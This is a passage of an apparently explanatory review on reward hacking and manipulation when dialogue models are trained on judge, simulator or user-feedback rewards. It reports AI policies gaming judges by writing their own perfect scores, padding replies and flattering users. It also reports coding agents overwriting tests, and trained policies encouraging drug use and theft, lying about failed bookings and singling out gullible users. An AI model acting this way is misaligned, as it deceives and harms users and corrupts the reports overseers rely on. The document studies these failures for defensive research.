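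The comparison with a fixed penalty is less convincing, because a somewhat lower fixed value might also have ended near 30%. The lower satisfaction without any penalty is also odd, since an agent free to offer vouchers could copy the restricted agent's behaviour. Perhaps the penalty led the agent to find better ways of calming customers, but the difference of 0.14 is not much larger than the variation of 0.10 between repeated tests.

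The other parts of the reward had clearer effects. Removing the quality score for each turn lowered the agent's logic score from 10.07 to 9.56 out of 12. Training with only the quality score raised logic to 10.21, but satisfaction fell to 2.42 and the voucher rate rose to 41.2%.

Unlike a minimum standard for each reply, a limit on the average leaves open which customers get the vouchers. The penalty for a voucher is the same whether the customer's dinner never arrived or was five minutes late, so the agent has to learn that distinction from the satisfaction and quality scores. If simulated customers who complain more loudly gain more satisfaction from a voucher, the agent may learn to compensate the loudest customers rather than those with the best claim.

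## Gaming the judge and the simulator

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward but doesn't improve, or even harms, what the developer wanted the reward to measure. Ordinary training can cause this without any deliberate trick. If replies that begin with a certain word happen to score slightly better, each update makes that word more common, and after a few hundred steps it may open most replies.

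### An exact definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy is what the program measures, and the true reward stands for what the developer actually wants. Let J be the average total reward of a policy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)  and  J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

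A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts two of the rooms, it never gives a worse result a higher score. If it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen.

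One might hope to avoid this with a proxy that ranks all replies correctly, but that isn't enough. Suppose there are three possible replies to a message, with these invented values:

| Reply | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 3 |
| Decent | 2 | 1 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The true and proxy rewards rank the replies in the same order. A policy that always gives the decent reply has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives the excellent reply half the time and the useless one otherwise averages 1.5 on both. The erratic policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the steady one has the higher true reward.

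Language models generate words partly at random, so random mixtures of policies are always available to them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such mixture is allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a sum weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

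Almost every useful reward for dialogue is therefore hackable in this sense. The definition requires only that a harmful "improvement" exists, and training may never find it. Often both rewards rise at first, and the true one falls later. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training, and calls it hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one above. Suppose a counselling model improves from 3.0 to 3.7 on the true measure, then slips to 3.4 while its proxy keeps rising. The slip meets the first definition but not the second, because the model is still better than when it started.

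### Telling it apart from other problems

A disappointing policy hasn't necessarily hacked its reward.

| Problem | Measured reward | What is wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Low | The policy can't do the task | The score already shows it |
| Reward hacking | High | The score overrates the conversation | Have people or another judge rate the same conversations |
| Overfitting to one simulator | High | The behaviour works only with this simulated user | Keep the judge and change the simulated user |
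| Harmful influence on a person | High | The person really is pleased, but by harmful means | Follow what happens to the person later |

The policy that encouraged the illustrator's anger in the example from Wei and colleagues received a reward of only 0.10, so its failure was visible in the score. The other three problems are harder to notice. If the developer defines the true reward as the benefit to real users, all three can satisfy the formal definition, but they need different remedies. A better judge doesn't help a policy trained with only one kind of user. When the simulated user also supplies the score, as in RLVER, replacing it changes both the conversation and the measurement, so the developer can't tell from a lower score which change caused it.

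### Weak points of the loop

| Part | What a policy can exploit |
|---|---|
| Judge | Gaps in its instructions, or its readiness to believe what the text says about itself |
| Reward model | Surface habits that were common in the replies people preferred |
| Simulated reaction | A user who agrees too easily |
| Reported state | A mood score that rises in response to certain phrases |
| Stopping rule | An ending that fixes the score at a favourable moment |

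A crude way to exploit a judge is to tell it what score to give. *OdysSim* (2026), which trained models to imitate human behaviour, found that its model did this in SOTOPIA's social situations by adding statements to its character's lines that the relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such statements in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. The rate fell to nearly zero after the researchers added a penalty for each detection. Because the same detector supplied both the penalty and the measurement, some of the decline could come from statements that it no longer detected.

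The same project used judges that subtracted points for each mistake. The model learned to write short, vague replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong. Scoring with a rubric, together with rewards for matching the length and vocabulary of real replies, stopped this. MiniMax's Role-Play Bench avoids the problem by counting vague content as an error.

A policy can exploit simulated users' reactions because many language models agree too readily. In their comparison of static and interactive training, Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated user may accept the policy's mistakes, so that training rewards the user's approval instead of a correct solution. For example, a simulated mathematics student might accept a wrong proof.

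Stopping rules get less attention. RLVER's simulated user leaves when its emotion score reaches 100, so it cannot discover in the next turn that the advice was hollow. In EIBench, Zhu and colleagues instruct the simulated user to stop only when several suitable replies have led to a stable resolution, or when the conversation has become empty pleasantries. They also set a scale for changes in the user's state: 1 or 2 points for a generic acknowledgement, 3 to 5 for a reply that deals with the actual concern, and 6 to 8 for one that really shifts the user's position. Stock phrases are then less likely to earn large rewards, if the language model follows the scale.

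### A judge that had passed its tests

Developers usually check a judge against human ratings before using it. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) did this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* and still ended up with severe reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next line of everyday conversations. A judge compared each attempt with the line a person had written, giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the information.

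They had also tried criteria for intention and style, but dropped them because even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, agreed poorly with people on these. On the two remaining criteria, Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5. The cheaper judge used in training was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5.

During training, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that wrote private reasoning first. But the average log-probability that the model assigned to the real human line (closer to zero is better) fell, and so did how often two annotators preferred the model's line to the real one without knowing which was which.

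| Training | Log-probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation of the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models padded their lines, repeated earlier turns word for word, reaffirmed details that both speakers already knew, and asked needless questions. Some put several alternative lines in parentheses. A long line with several alternatives is more likely to contain what the person said, which would help satisfy a judge that checks for missing information. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviors, but others replaced them.

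Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of the cost, they didn't train with it, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger judge would have prevented hacking. The models had learned these tricks by training against the small Qwen model, and a policy trained against Claude might have found different ones. The correlations measured on ordinary replies before training were also of limited use, because the trained models soon produced very unusual replies.

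The last row of the table uses a reward without a judge. The model writes private reasoning, and its reward is the log-probability it then assigns to the person's real line. Padding can't raise this reward, because only the person's text is scored. Reasoning, which had made the hacking worse, helped with this reward. But the method needs a real human line to predict, so it suits training simulated users better than training assistants, whose replies should often be better than the recorded ones.

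### Dynalize: watching a reward model fail

The counselling study *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tracked the hacking of a preference reward model over whole training runs and tested a remedy called Dynalize. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned for clinical work. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 alternative replies to each of 32 recorded conversations. The researchers trained the reward model on about 30,000 preference samples based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

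The researchers used MindEval as an outside measure. In it, the policy talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. They repeated the experiment with short stories, using a public reward model and a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. In the table, "end" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Task and reward | Benchmark, peak | Benchmark, end | Reward model's score, end |
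|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training with the reward model alone kept raising the reward, but the benchmark score rose at first and then fell. A developer who watched only the reward would have picked the worse policy in both tasks.

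The drop in counselling scores was largely due to style. About half of it came from one criterion, which covers natural language and avoiding repeated phrases and formulas. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 undesirable patterns that Dynalize had identified in its own run, and the average reply showed more than four. In the other task, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

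In one example, a person says that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone begins with "Okay", recounts the person's week, points out signs of progress, and offers three exercises for a family brunch that morning. The Dynalize policy asks what happened when the irritation took over. A psychologist might well approve of each part of the longer reply in some other conversation, but the policy that produced it had learned to include nearly all of them in nearly every reply.

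### How the penalties work

Dynalize keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties that change during training:

reward = score from the reward model − λ × (number of active penalties that the reply triggers)

The weight λ was 0.5. Suppose a padded reply gets 2.0 from the reward model and triggers three penalties, while a plain one gets 1.2 and triggers none. Their rewards are 0.5 and 1.2, so the plain reply wins. The list of penalties develops as follows:

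1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. Labels show which of them the update is reinforcing.
2. It looks for a bad habit among the reinforced replies and describes it so that a judge can recognise it in a single reply. The habit must appear in replies to at least two different conversations.
3. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. At most one new penalty is added each time.
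4. A smaller judge checks every new reply against the whole list.
5. When none of the sampled replies triggers a penalty any more, the program removes it.

All this happens alongside training, so training doesn't have to wait for new penalties. The habits in the counselling run included asking several questions at once, crediting people with insights they hadn't expressed, and hedging simple observations.

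A penalty can only work while some replies still lack the habit, because the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. If all 16 replies to a conversation trigger the same penalty, the subtraction cancels it and the policy learns nothing from it. The "Okay" openings also spread under Dynalize until a penalty covered them.

Dynalize also beat the best checkpoint from training with the reward model alone (3.92 against 3.69), so it helps more than stopping that training early would. It didn't eliminate the problem, since its MindEval score had slipped to 3.80 by the final step. The same language model proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged MindEval, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when two other models rated the same conversations, its lead at the end was at least as large (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45). No people rated the conversations, so "true"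 quality here is still only as judged by language models.

The penalties also have weaknesses. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works or why a symptom matters. If all five were active, one such explanation could lower the reward by 2.5 points, which is large compared with the average reward model score of about 1. Some patients benefit from knowing why they should do an exercise, so a proposer biased against explanations could train the policy to omit useful ones, even while its penalties correct an existing bias.

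### Two remedies that didn't stop the hacking

The main experiment scored single replies to recorded conversations. Letting the policy hold longer conversations might discourage repetition, because the reward model could then mark down five replies in a row that begin with "Okay". The researchers tested this with a simulated patient. Each rollout started from a recorded conversation and continued for up to four replies by the policy. The reward model scored each reply based on the reply and everything before it, and the rollout's reward was the average of these scores.

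As before, the MindEval score rose and then declined with the reward model alone, even as the reward kept climbing, but stayed high with Dynalize, which subtracted each penalty at most once per rollout. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give the numbers. By step 195, Dynalize had found 13 bad habits, including familiar ones such as asking several questions at once and asking questions with ready-made options. The simulated patient supplied new context, but the reward still came from the same flawed model, so there was no particular reason for its preferences to change. The experiment covered only four replies, and repetition might become more obvious over forty.

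The second remedy was to correct the reward model. The researchers built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the replies that Dynalize had collected. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored high on the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences was 78.61%, practically the same as the original model's 78.48%.

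The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly with different habits. It praised people's remarks about themselves as "really useful", asked about the effects of exercises they hadn't tried yet, and sometimes ended a conversation with a single word such as "Night." That last habit may be an overcorrection, since many of the new pairs presumably taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies. The two accuracies were nearly identical, so a test on held-out preferences reveals little about hacking. More rounds of retraining might have produced a robust reward model, but each round requires a new training run for the policy.

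### Is an emotion score harder to game?

RLVER's developers hoped to avoid such problems by replacing the reward model with a simulated user's emotion score. They call the score deterministic and verifiable, and argue that it avoids the "opacity pitfalls of learned reward functions". Their argument has three steps:

1. The emotion score is deterministic, so the same conversation always gets the same score.
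2. A deterministic score is verifiable.
3. A verifiable score is hard to game.

The first step is true of the program's arithmetic, but DeepSeek-V3 chooses each change in the score, and a language model's output usually varies from one run to the next. A developer can largely remove this variation by having the model always choose the most likely next word, so the first step is at least achievable.

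The second step is wrong because a repeatable score can still be incorrect, like the reading from a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too little. In mathematics, the correct answer is fixed before the policy writes anything. RLVER has no such independent answer, because the score depends on how a language model interprets the policy's words. The simulated user's written reasons make a suspicious score easier to inspect than a bare number from a reward model. But the same model produces both the reasons and the score, so a manipulative reply can influence both.

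Policies also game rewards that programs can check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must find a general rule that fits a set of examples. After training, models exploited unstated assumptions in the checking program and passed without doing the intended reasoning. The paper also cites coding agents that overwrote the tests for their own programs.

Consistency can even make a simulator easier to exploit. If a phrase raises the score every time the policy uses it, every update reinforces the phrase, whereas the effect of a single accidental increase soon averages out.

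Some features of RLVER's simulator make gaming harder, such as the limit of 10 points per turn and the hidden intentions. As one of two pieces of evidence that their policy learned real empathy, Wang and colleagues report that higher emotion scores didn't simply come with longer replies. With PPO, the thinking policy was at first more concise than the non-thinking one, and its replies grew longer only after it had become better at raising the score. This is good evidence against padding, but it doesn't rule out other ways of gaming the simulator.

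The thinking policy trained with PPO also came to use "deep empathy" more than eight times as often as at the start, and the emotion score rose by an average of 4.09 points when it did. The simulated user supplied that score, so the increase shows what it rewards but can't show that the reward is right. The "deep empathy" category also includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself, such as a memory of crying in secret during a hard year at school. A language model would have to invent such a story, and the simulated user has no way of checking it. The published frequencies don't separate these replies from replies that show a careful understanding of the user's needs.

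When Huang and colleagues later tested an RLVER policy with a newer language model as the judge, the policy scored far lower on the Sentient Benchmark than in the original tests, while the untrained model scored only slightly lower. Part of the original gain may therefore have depended on DeepSeek-V3's particular preferences. However, the newer judge may have been stricter about good replies, and the two studies may have trained their policies differently.

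### What diverse users repair

Wang and colleagues also argue that a wide range of users makes reward hacking less likely. This can be true of tricks that work on only some kinds of user. Suppose a trick raises the mood of one of eight equally common kinds of user by 8 points and lowers everyone else's by 2. It loses 0.75 points on average, so training discourages it, whereas training with only the first kind of user would reinforce it. But adding personas doesn't help against a trick that gains 2 points with every user because it exploits a flaw in the language model that scores them all. A developer would need simulators built on different models, and even these may share some flaws.

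A varied population also has an average preference, which may be a poor one to satisfy. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with users who privately want validation. They tested the model on Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, it told 34% of them that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the proportion of validation-seekers among the training users raised this share by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to another. When training included no validation-seekers, the share stayed between 34 and 36%.

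Some posts ended by asking to be told if the writer was wrong, but this did little or nothing to limit the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Across the six training runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it.

The policy hadn't lost its ability to distinguish the two groups. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a standard quantity from signal-detection theory,

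d′ = z(share of blameless posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. Going from no validation-seekers to 50% raised d′ by 0.12, so the policy separated the groups at least as well as before, while endorsing both more often.

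Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. The simulated users who sought validation did get it, so the emotion score was accurate for them. But if the developer wants support to be honest as well as kind, the measured reward rose while the true reward fell, which fits the formal definition of reward hacking. This was possible because the users wanted different things, and the policy could rarely tell from the opening message which of them wanted validation.

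Replacing the emotion score with a judge didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge that rated whole conversations from 1 to 10 without access to the user's hidden intention or emotion score. Its instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% still increased endorsement by 13.1 points among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17.4 points with the emotion score. The judge had access to the user's reactions, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion score, so it probably rewarded similar replies.

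Common benchmarks did not show the change. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model and 15 trained ones scored between 48 and 58, and their ranking was unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. The problem also appears in models released by others. Five of six usable models trained for empathy were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Endorsement rose by only 3 to 6 points for RLVER's own GRPO model, but from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. These models differ from their base models in more than the mix of users, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

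Zhang and colleagues also tried to penalise endorsement directly during training, but the results varied from run to run. One version of the penalty eliminated endorsement in the first run, reduced it in the second and did not reduce it in the third.

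## When changing the user becomes the way to earn reward

With a consequence reward, the policy earns reward by changing something about a person, such as their mood or a decision. Good advice can do this, but so can flattery or a lie. Suppose a lonely user starts a conversation with a mood of 40. One policy helps the user write to an old friend, while another tells the user that nobody else will ever understand them as well as it does. If both conversations end at 80, a reward that depends only on the final mood is the same for both. If isolation raises the mood of more users than encouragement does, training will favour isolation.

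In most of the reward hacking described in the previous section, conversations scored higher than they deserved. Here the score can be accurate because the user does feel better, so a more realistic simulated user or a better measurement of mood wouldn't solve the problem. The developer has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of improving the user's mood.

### Telling help from manipulation

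A developer could ask whether a reply works without creating false beliefs, whether the user would still approve after learning how it worked and what it led to, and whether the reply serves the user's own goals. Each question has a clear answer in some cases and a doubtful one in others.

| Case | Truthful? | Approved later? | Serves the user's goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly comfort that slowly replaces the user's friends | Usually | Perhaps, since the user is now attached | Yes if the goal is to feel better tonight, no if it is to be less lonely |
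| A frank objection to the food truck plan | Yes | Probably | Yes if the goal is a secure income, no if it is encouragement |
| Honest arguments that persuade a contented smoker to quit | Yes | Probably | Not the goal they came with |
| An invented test result that persuades the same smoker to quit | No | The result perhaps, the method probably not | Not the goal they came with |

Later approval has to cover the method as well as the result, as the smoker example shows. The smoker may be glad to have quit and still resent the lie, but can only resent it after finding out. Under the test of the user's own goals, even the honest arguments would count as interference, although most people would call them help.

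The hardest case is a companion that comforts users in a way that makes them dependent on it. Every message may be true, and the user may warmly recommend the companion to others. But that recommendation is weak evidence that the relationship is good for the user, because the policy helped create the attachment behind it. Comparing the result with what the user originally wanted may not settle the question, because people are entitled to change their minds.

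Truthfulness is the easiest of the three to check during training, at least for claims about facts that the developer knows. But this check doesn't catch a policy that misleads by choosing which true things to mention.

### Training on approval from gameable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, separately in four environments. Before this training, the model already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the test situations.

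| Environment | Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user feels tempted by a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Replies that hide the failure | To confirm false bookings, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
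| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Conversations in which they try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different opening situations for the four environments. The conversations were very short, with one or two replies from the policy. One round of training went like this:

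1. The policy talks to simulated users in 160 situations.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.
3. The program treats the best sixteenth of the conversations (10 of 160) as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) updates the policy, and the next round starts with the new version.

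The researchers simulated the thumbs indirectly because language models were very bad at following instructions to give only occasional feedback. They chose KTO because companies collect thumbs for single replies, whereas the usual preference training needs two replies to the same message. KTO compares the policy with a reference copy. Let *r* be the logarithm of the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference copy, and let *z* be a baseline for how far the policy has moved from the reference in general. Training then raises

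σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up reply, and σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down reply

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets how quickly it rises. Approved replies become more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a reply whose probability has already changed a lot in the intended direction receives little further push.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction is considering stealing medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained policy calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing, and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. In booking-assistance conversations, the policy told users it had made reservations when the booking tool had returned an error. These lies earned good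 ratings because the conversation ended before the user could discover them.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same kinds of behaviour. Some of it also spread between environments. For example, a policy trained only in action-advice began to lie consistently about bookings.

### Finding the two per cent

Not every user in therapy-talk would realistically want encouragement for a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with users who preferred sound advice. They also gave the policy a description of each user's background and character, which presented gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the others appropriately.

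A calculation with invented numbers shows why the small share offers little protection. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. A policy that encouraged everyone would change its average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84

so training would discourage this. But a policy that recognises gameable users gains 3 points with each of them and loses nothing with the rest. If it is unsure, and gives a probability *p* to the user being gameable, encouragement pays whenever 3p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means *p* above 62.5%. A diverse population of users works against a policy that treats everyone alike, but not against one that can tell them apart.

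The word "gullible" might seem to give the game away, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the policy learned to target the red group. It did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
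- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the policy struggled to separate the groups in one turn but managed it in two.
- When the opening situations were identical, the policy could learn about the user only from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The identical openings resemble the set-up in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, where the policy couldn't distinguish the users who wanted validation and became more agreeable with everyone. The same incentive can therefore lead a policy to target particular users or flatter everyone, depending on how much it can learn about each user. Targeting is harder to notice because a developer who samples ordinary conversations will see mostly good ones.

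Standard tests largely failed to detect the harmful behaviour too. Training on gameable feedback often didn't change scores on two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. After therapy-talk training with 2% gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks didn't include the notes that triggered the behaviour.

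A policy's stated concern for a user's welfare does not rule out manipulation. Williams and colleagues prompted a trained therapy-talk policy to write private reasoning before its reply, which it had not done in training. One user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. In its reasoning, the policy described validating his beliefs as a duty to him, and it then told him to take a small hit. When it gave harmful advice, it almost always defended the advice in its reasoning as good for the user. However, the prompt pushed the model hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect what produced the reply.

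### Why safety data and filters backfired

The researchers first tried mixing safety data, drawn from public collections of preferred and rejected replies, into every round of training. In some runs it made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy-talk, the policy still learned to encourage harmful habits, but its benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought it had become safer. This probably happened because general safety data teaches good behaviour in general situations, while the simulated users kept rewarding harmful replies in the particular situations where those users appeared, and the policy could learn both.

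The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before it entered the training data and the program discarded any that the model considered harmful. The team tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff that excluded scores above 2. A fourth version used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits didn't reliably add up when the team combined them.

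In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto removed most of the obvious harm from the training data. The policy still learned some harmful behaviour, which must have come from borderline conversations that the veto let through. In action-advice and booking-assistance, the judge missed many of the subtler cases, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

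The veto stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of them instead. For example, one user wants a pass for a film festival but worries about reading subtitles. The booking tool fails, and the policy replies that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. This reply would pass a simple test of truthfulness because nothing in it is plainly false, but the policy is hiding the error and working against what the user asked for.

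In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. The veto removes the manipulation it detects, but the simulated users still reward whatever hides the error. The policy learns from the top-rated conversations that remain, and some of these contain manipulation the judge missed. A listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so the developer could exclude their feedback. Carroll thought the trained policy might already contain the necessary information, but the team hadn't tried this. The method would also need to work on people whose weaknesses the developer hadn't anticipated.

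### How realistic is the feedback?

Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, rather than to estimate how often it does. One can object that they built users who reward harm and then found that the policy learned to do harm. They agree that some details of their simulations are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't fail every time and real people who take up gambling don't always enjoy it. But the policy learned harmful behavior even when only 2% of users rewarded it, so only a small minority of real people would need to give this kind of feedback.

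They offer four reasons why some users would reward bad behaviour. Users like having their opinions confirmed, give feedback before the harm appears, and can't see everything the system did. A few may also reward bad behaviour deliberately, a danger that *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies separately.

This reply is strongest for therapy-talk, the only environment in which the team tested a small minority. It applies differently to booking-assistance, where errors are hidden and any user could believe a false confirmation. It is weakest for action-advice, where the simulation made every harmful choice pleasant. The 2% result also depends on the policy having information that identifies the minority. Products that remember past conversations may provide this information, but real cues will probably be less clear than a favourite colour.

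The experiment had no human users, partly because deploying increasingly manipulative models would have raised ethical problems. The researchers instead cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a lower-stakes user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of particular users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer.

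### Do larger models resist?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the environments with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced KTO with GRPO and made half the users gameable. A separate judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply exploited the user. The main measure was

exploitation gap = average score with gameable users − average score with other users

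Each run lasted 300 steps, and the researchers recorded its largest gap. They calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size, which is 1 if larger models always have larger gaps and −1 if they always have smaller ones.

| Environment | Correlation of the gap with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 |
| Action-advice | +0.81 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk and more in the other two environments. Therapy-talk and action-advice both involve people considering something harmful, but their prompts differ, which may explain the opposite trends. In therapy-talk, the prompt gives the policy the role of a therapist and describes the user's character. In action-advice, the policy is just a helpful chatbot and has to infer from the user's style whether they want validation.

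Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step to find out which difference from therapy-talk mattered. Giving the chatbot a therapist's role alone removed the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to that in therapy-talk only when they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models may therefore respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also be better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

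Size alone doesn't explain the protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. Safety training had apparently made harmful replies so rare that GRPO seldom had one to reinforce.

The choice of algorithm may explain why a safety-trained model of 8 billion parameters started giving harmful replies so quickly in the earlier experiment, although other parts of the set-up also changed. The KTO procedure used there picked the top 10 conversations from 160 different situations, which gave a rare harmful reply more chances to enter the training data. GRPO compared only five replies to the same user, so an unlikely harmful reply would usually not appear among them.

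A developer can't rely on a quick check before training. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero in therapy-talk, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models. In action-advice, models with safer scores on a sycophancy benchmark had smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.87), but the scores did not predict the gap well in therapy-talk.

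A policy could also earn reward without exploiting the user, by becoming a more attentive conversation partner. Asking the user a question raised simulated satisfaction in therapy-talk and action-advice, while cautious phrases, refusals and referrals to a professional lowered it. Some larger models reached high rewards in therapy-talk with little exploitation. But the feedback also discouraged telling someone to see a doctor, which can be the most important part of a reply.

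The simulated satisfaction scores are uncertain, since a second language model often disagreed with them. The judge of exploitation was more reliable. Three researchers rated 150 replies without seeing the judge's scores, and it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The experiment didn't repeat the test with 2% gameable users, and its largest models are small by current standards.

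### Evidence from deployed products

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days before publishing this explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

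OpenAI's usual tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the positive figures. It changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

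This is the best public evidence that real users' approval can push a widely used model in a harmful direction. It also shows why asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to check one trained for their approval. But the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison without the thumbs signal. OpenAI says the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, not that it was proven to cause it. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. The episode therefore supports the concern about flattery more strongly than the concern about targeting.

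Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. This evidence is only suggestive, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

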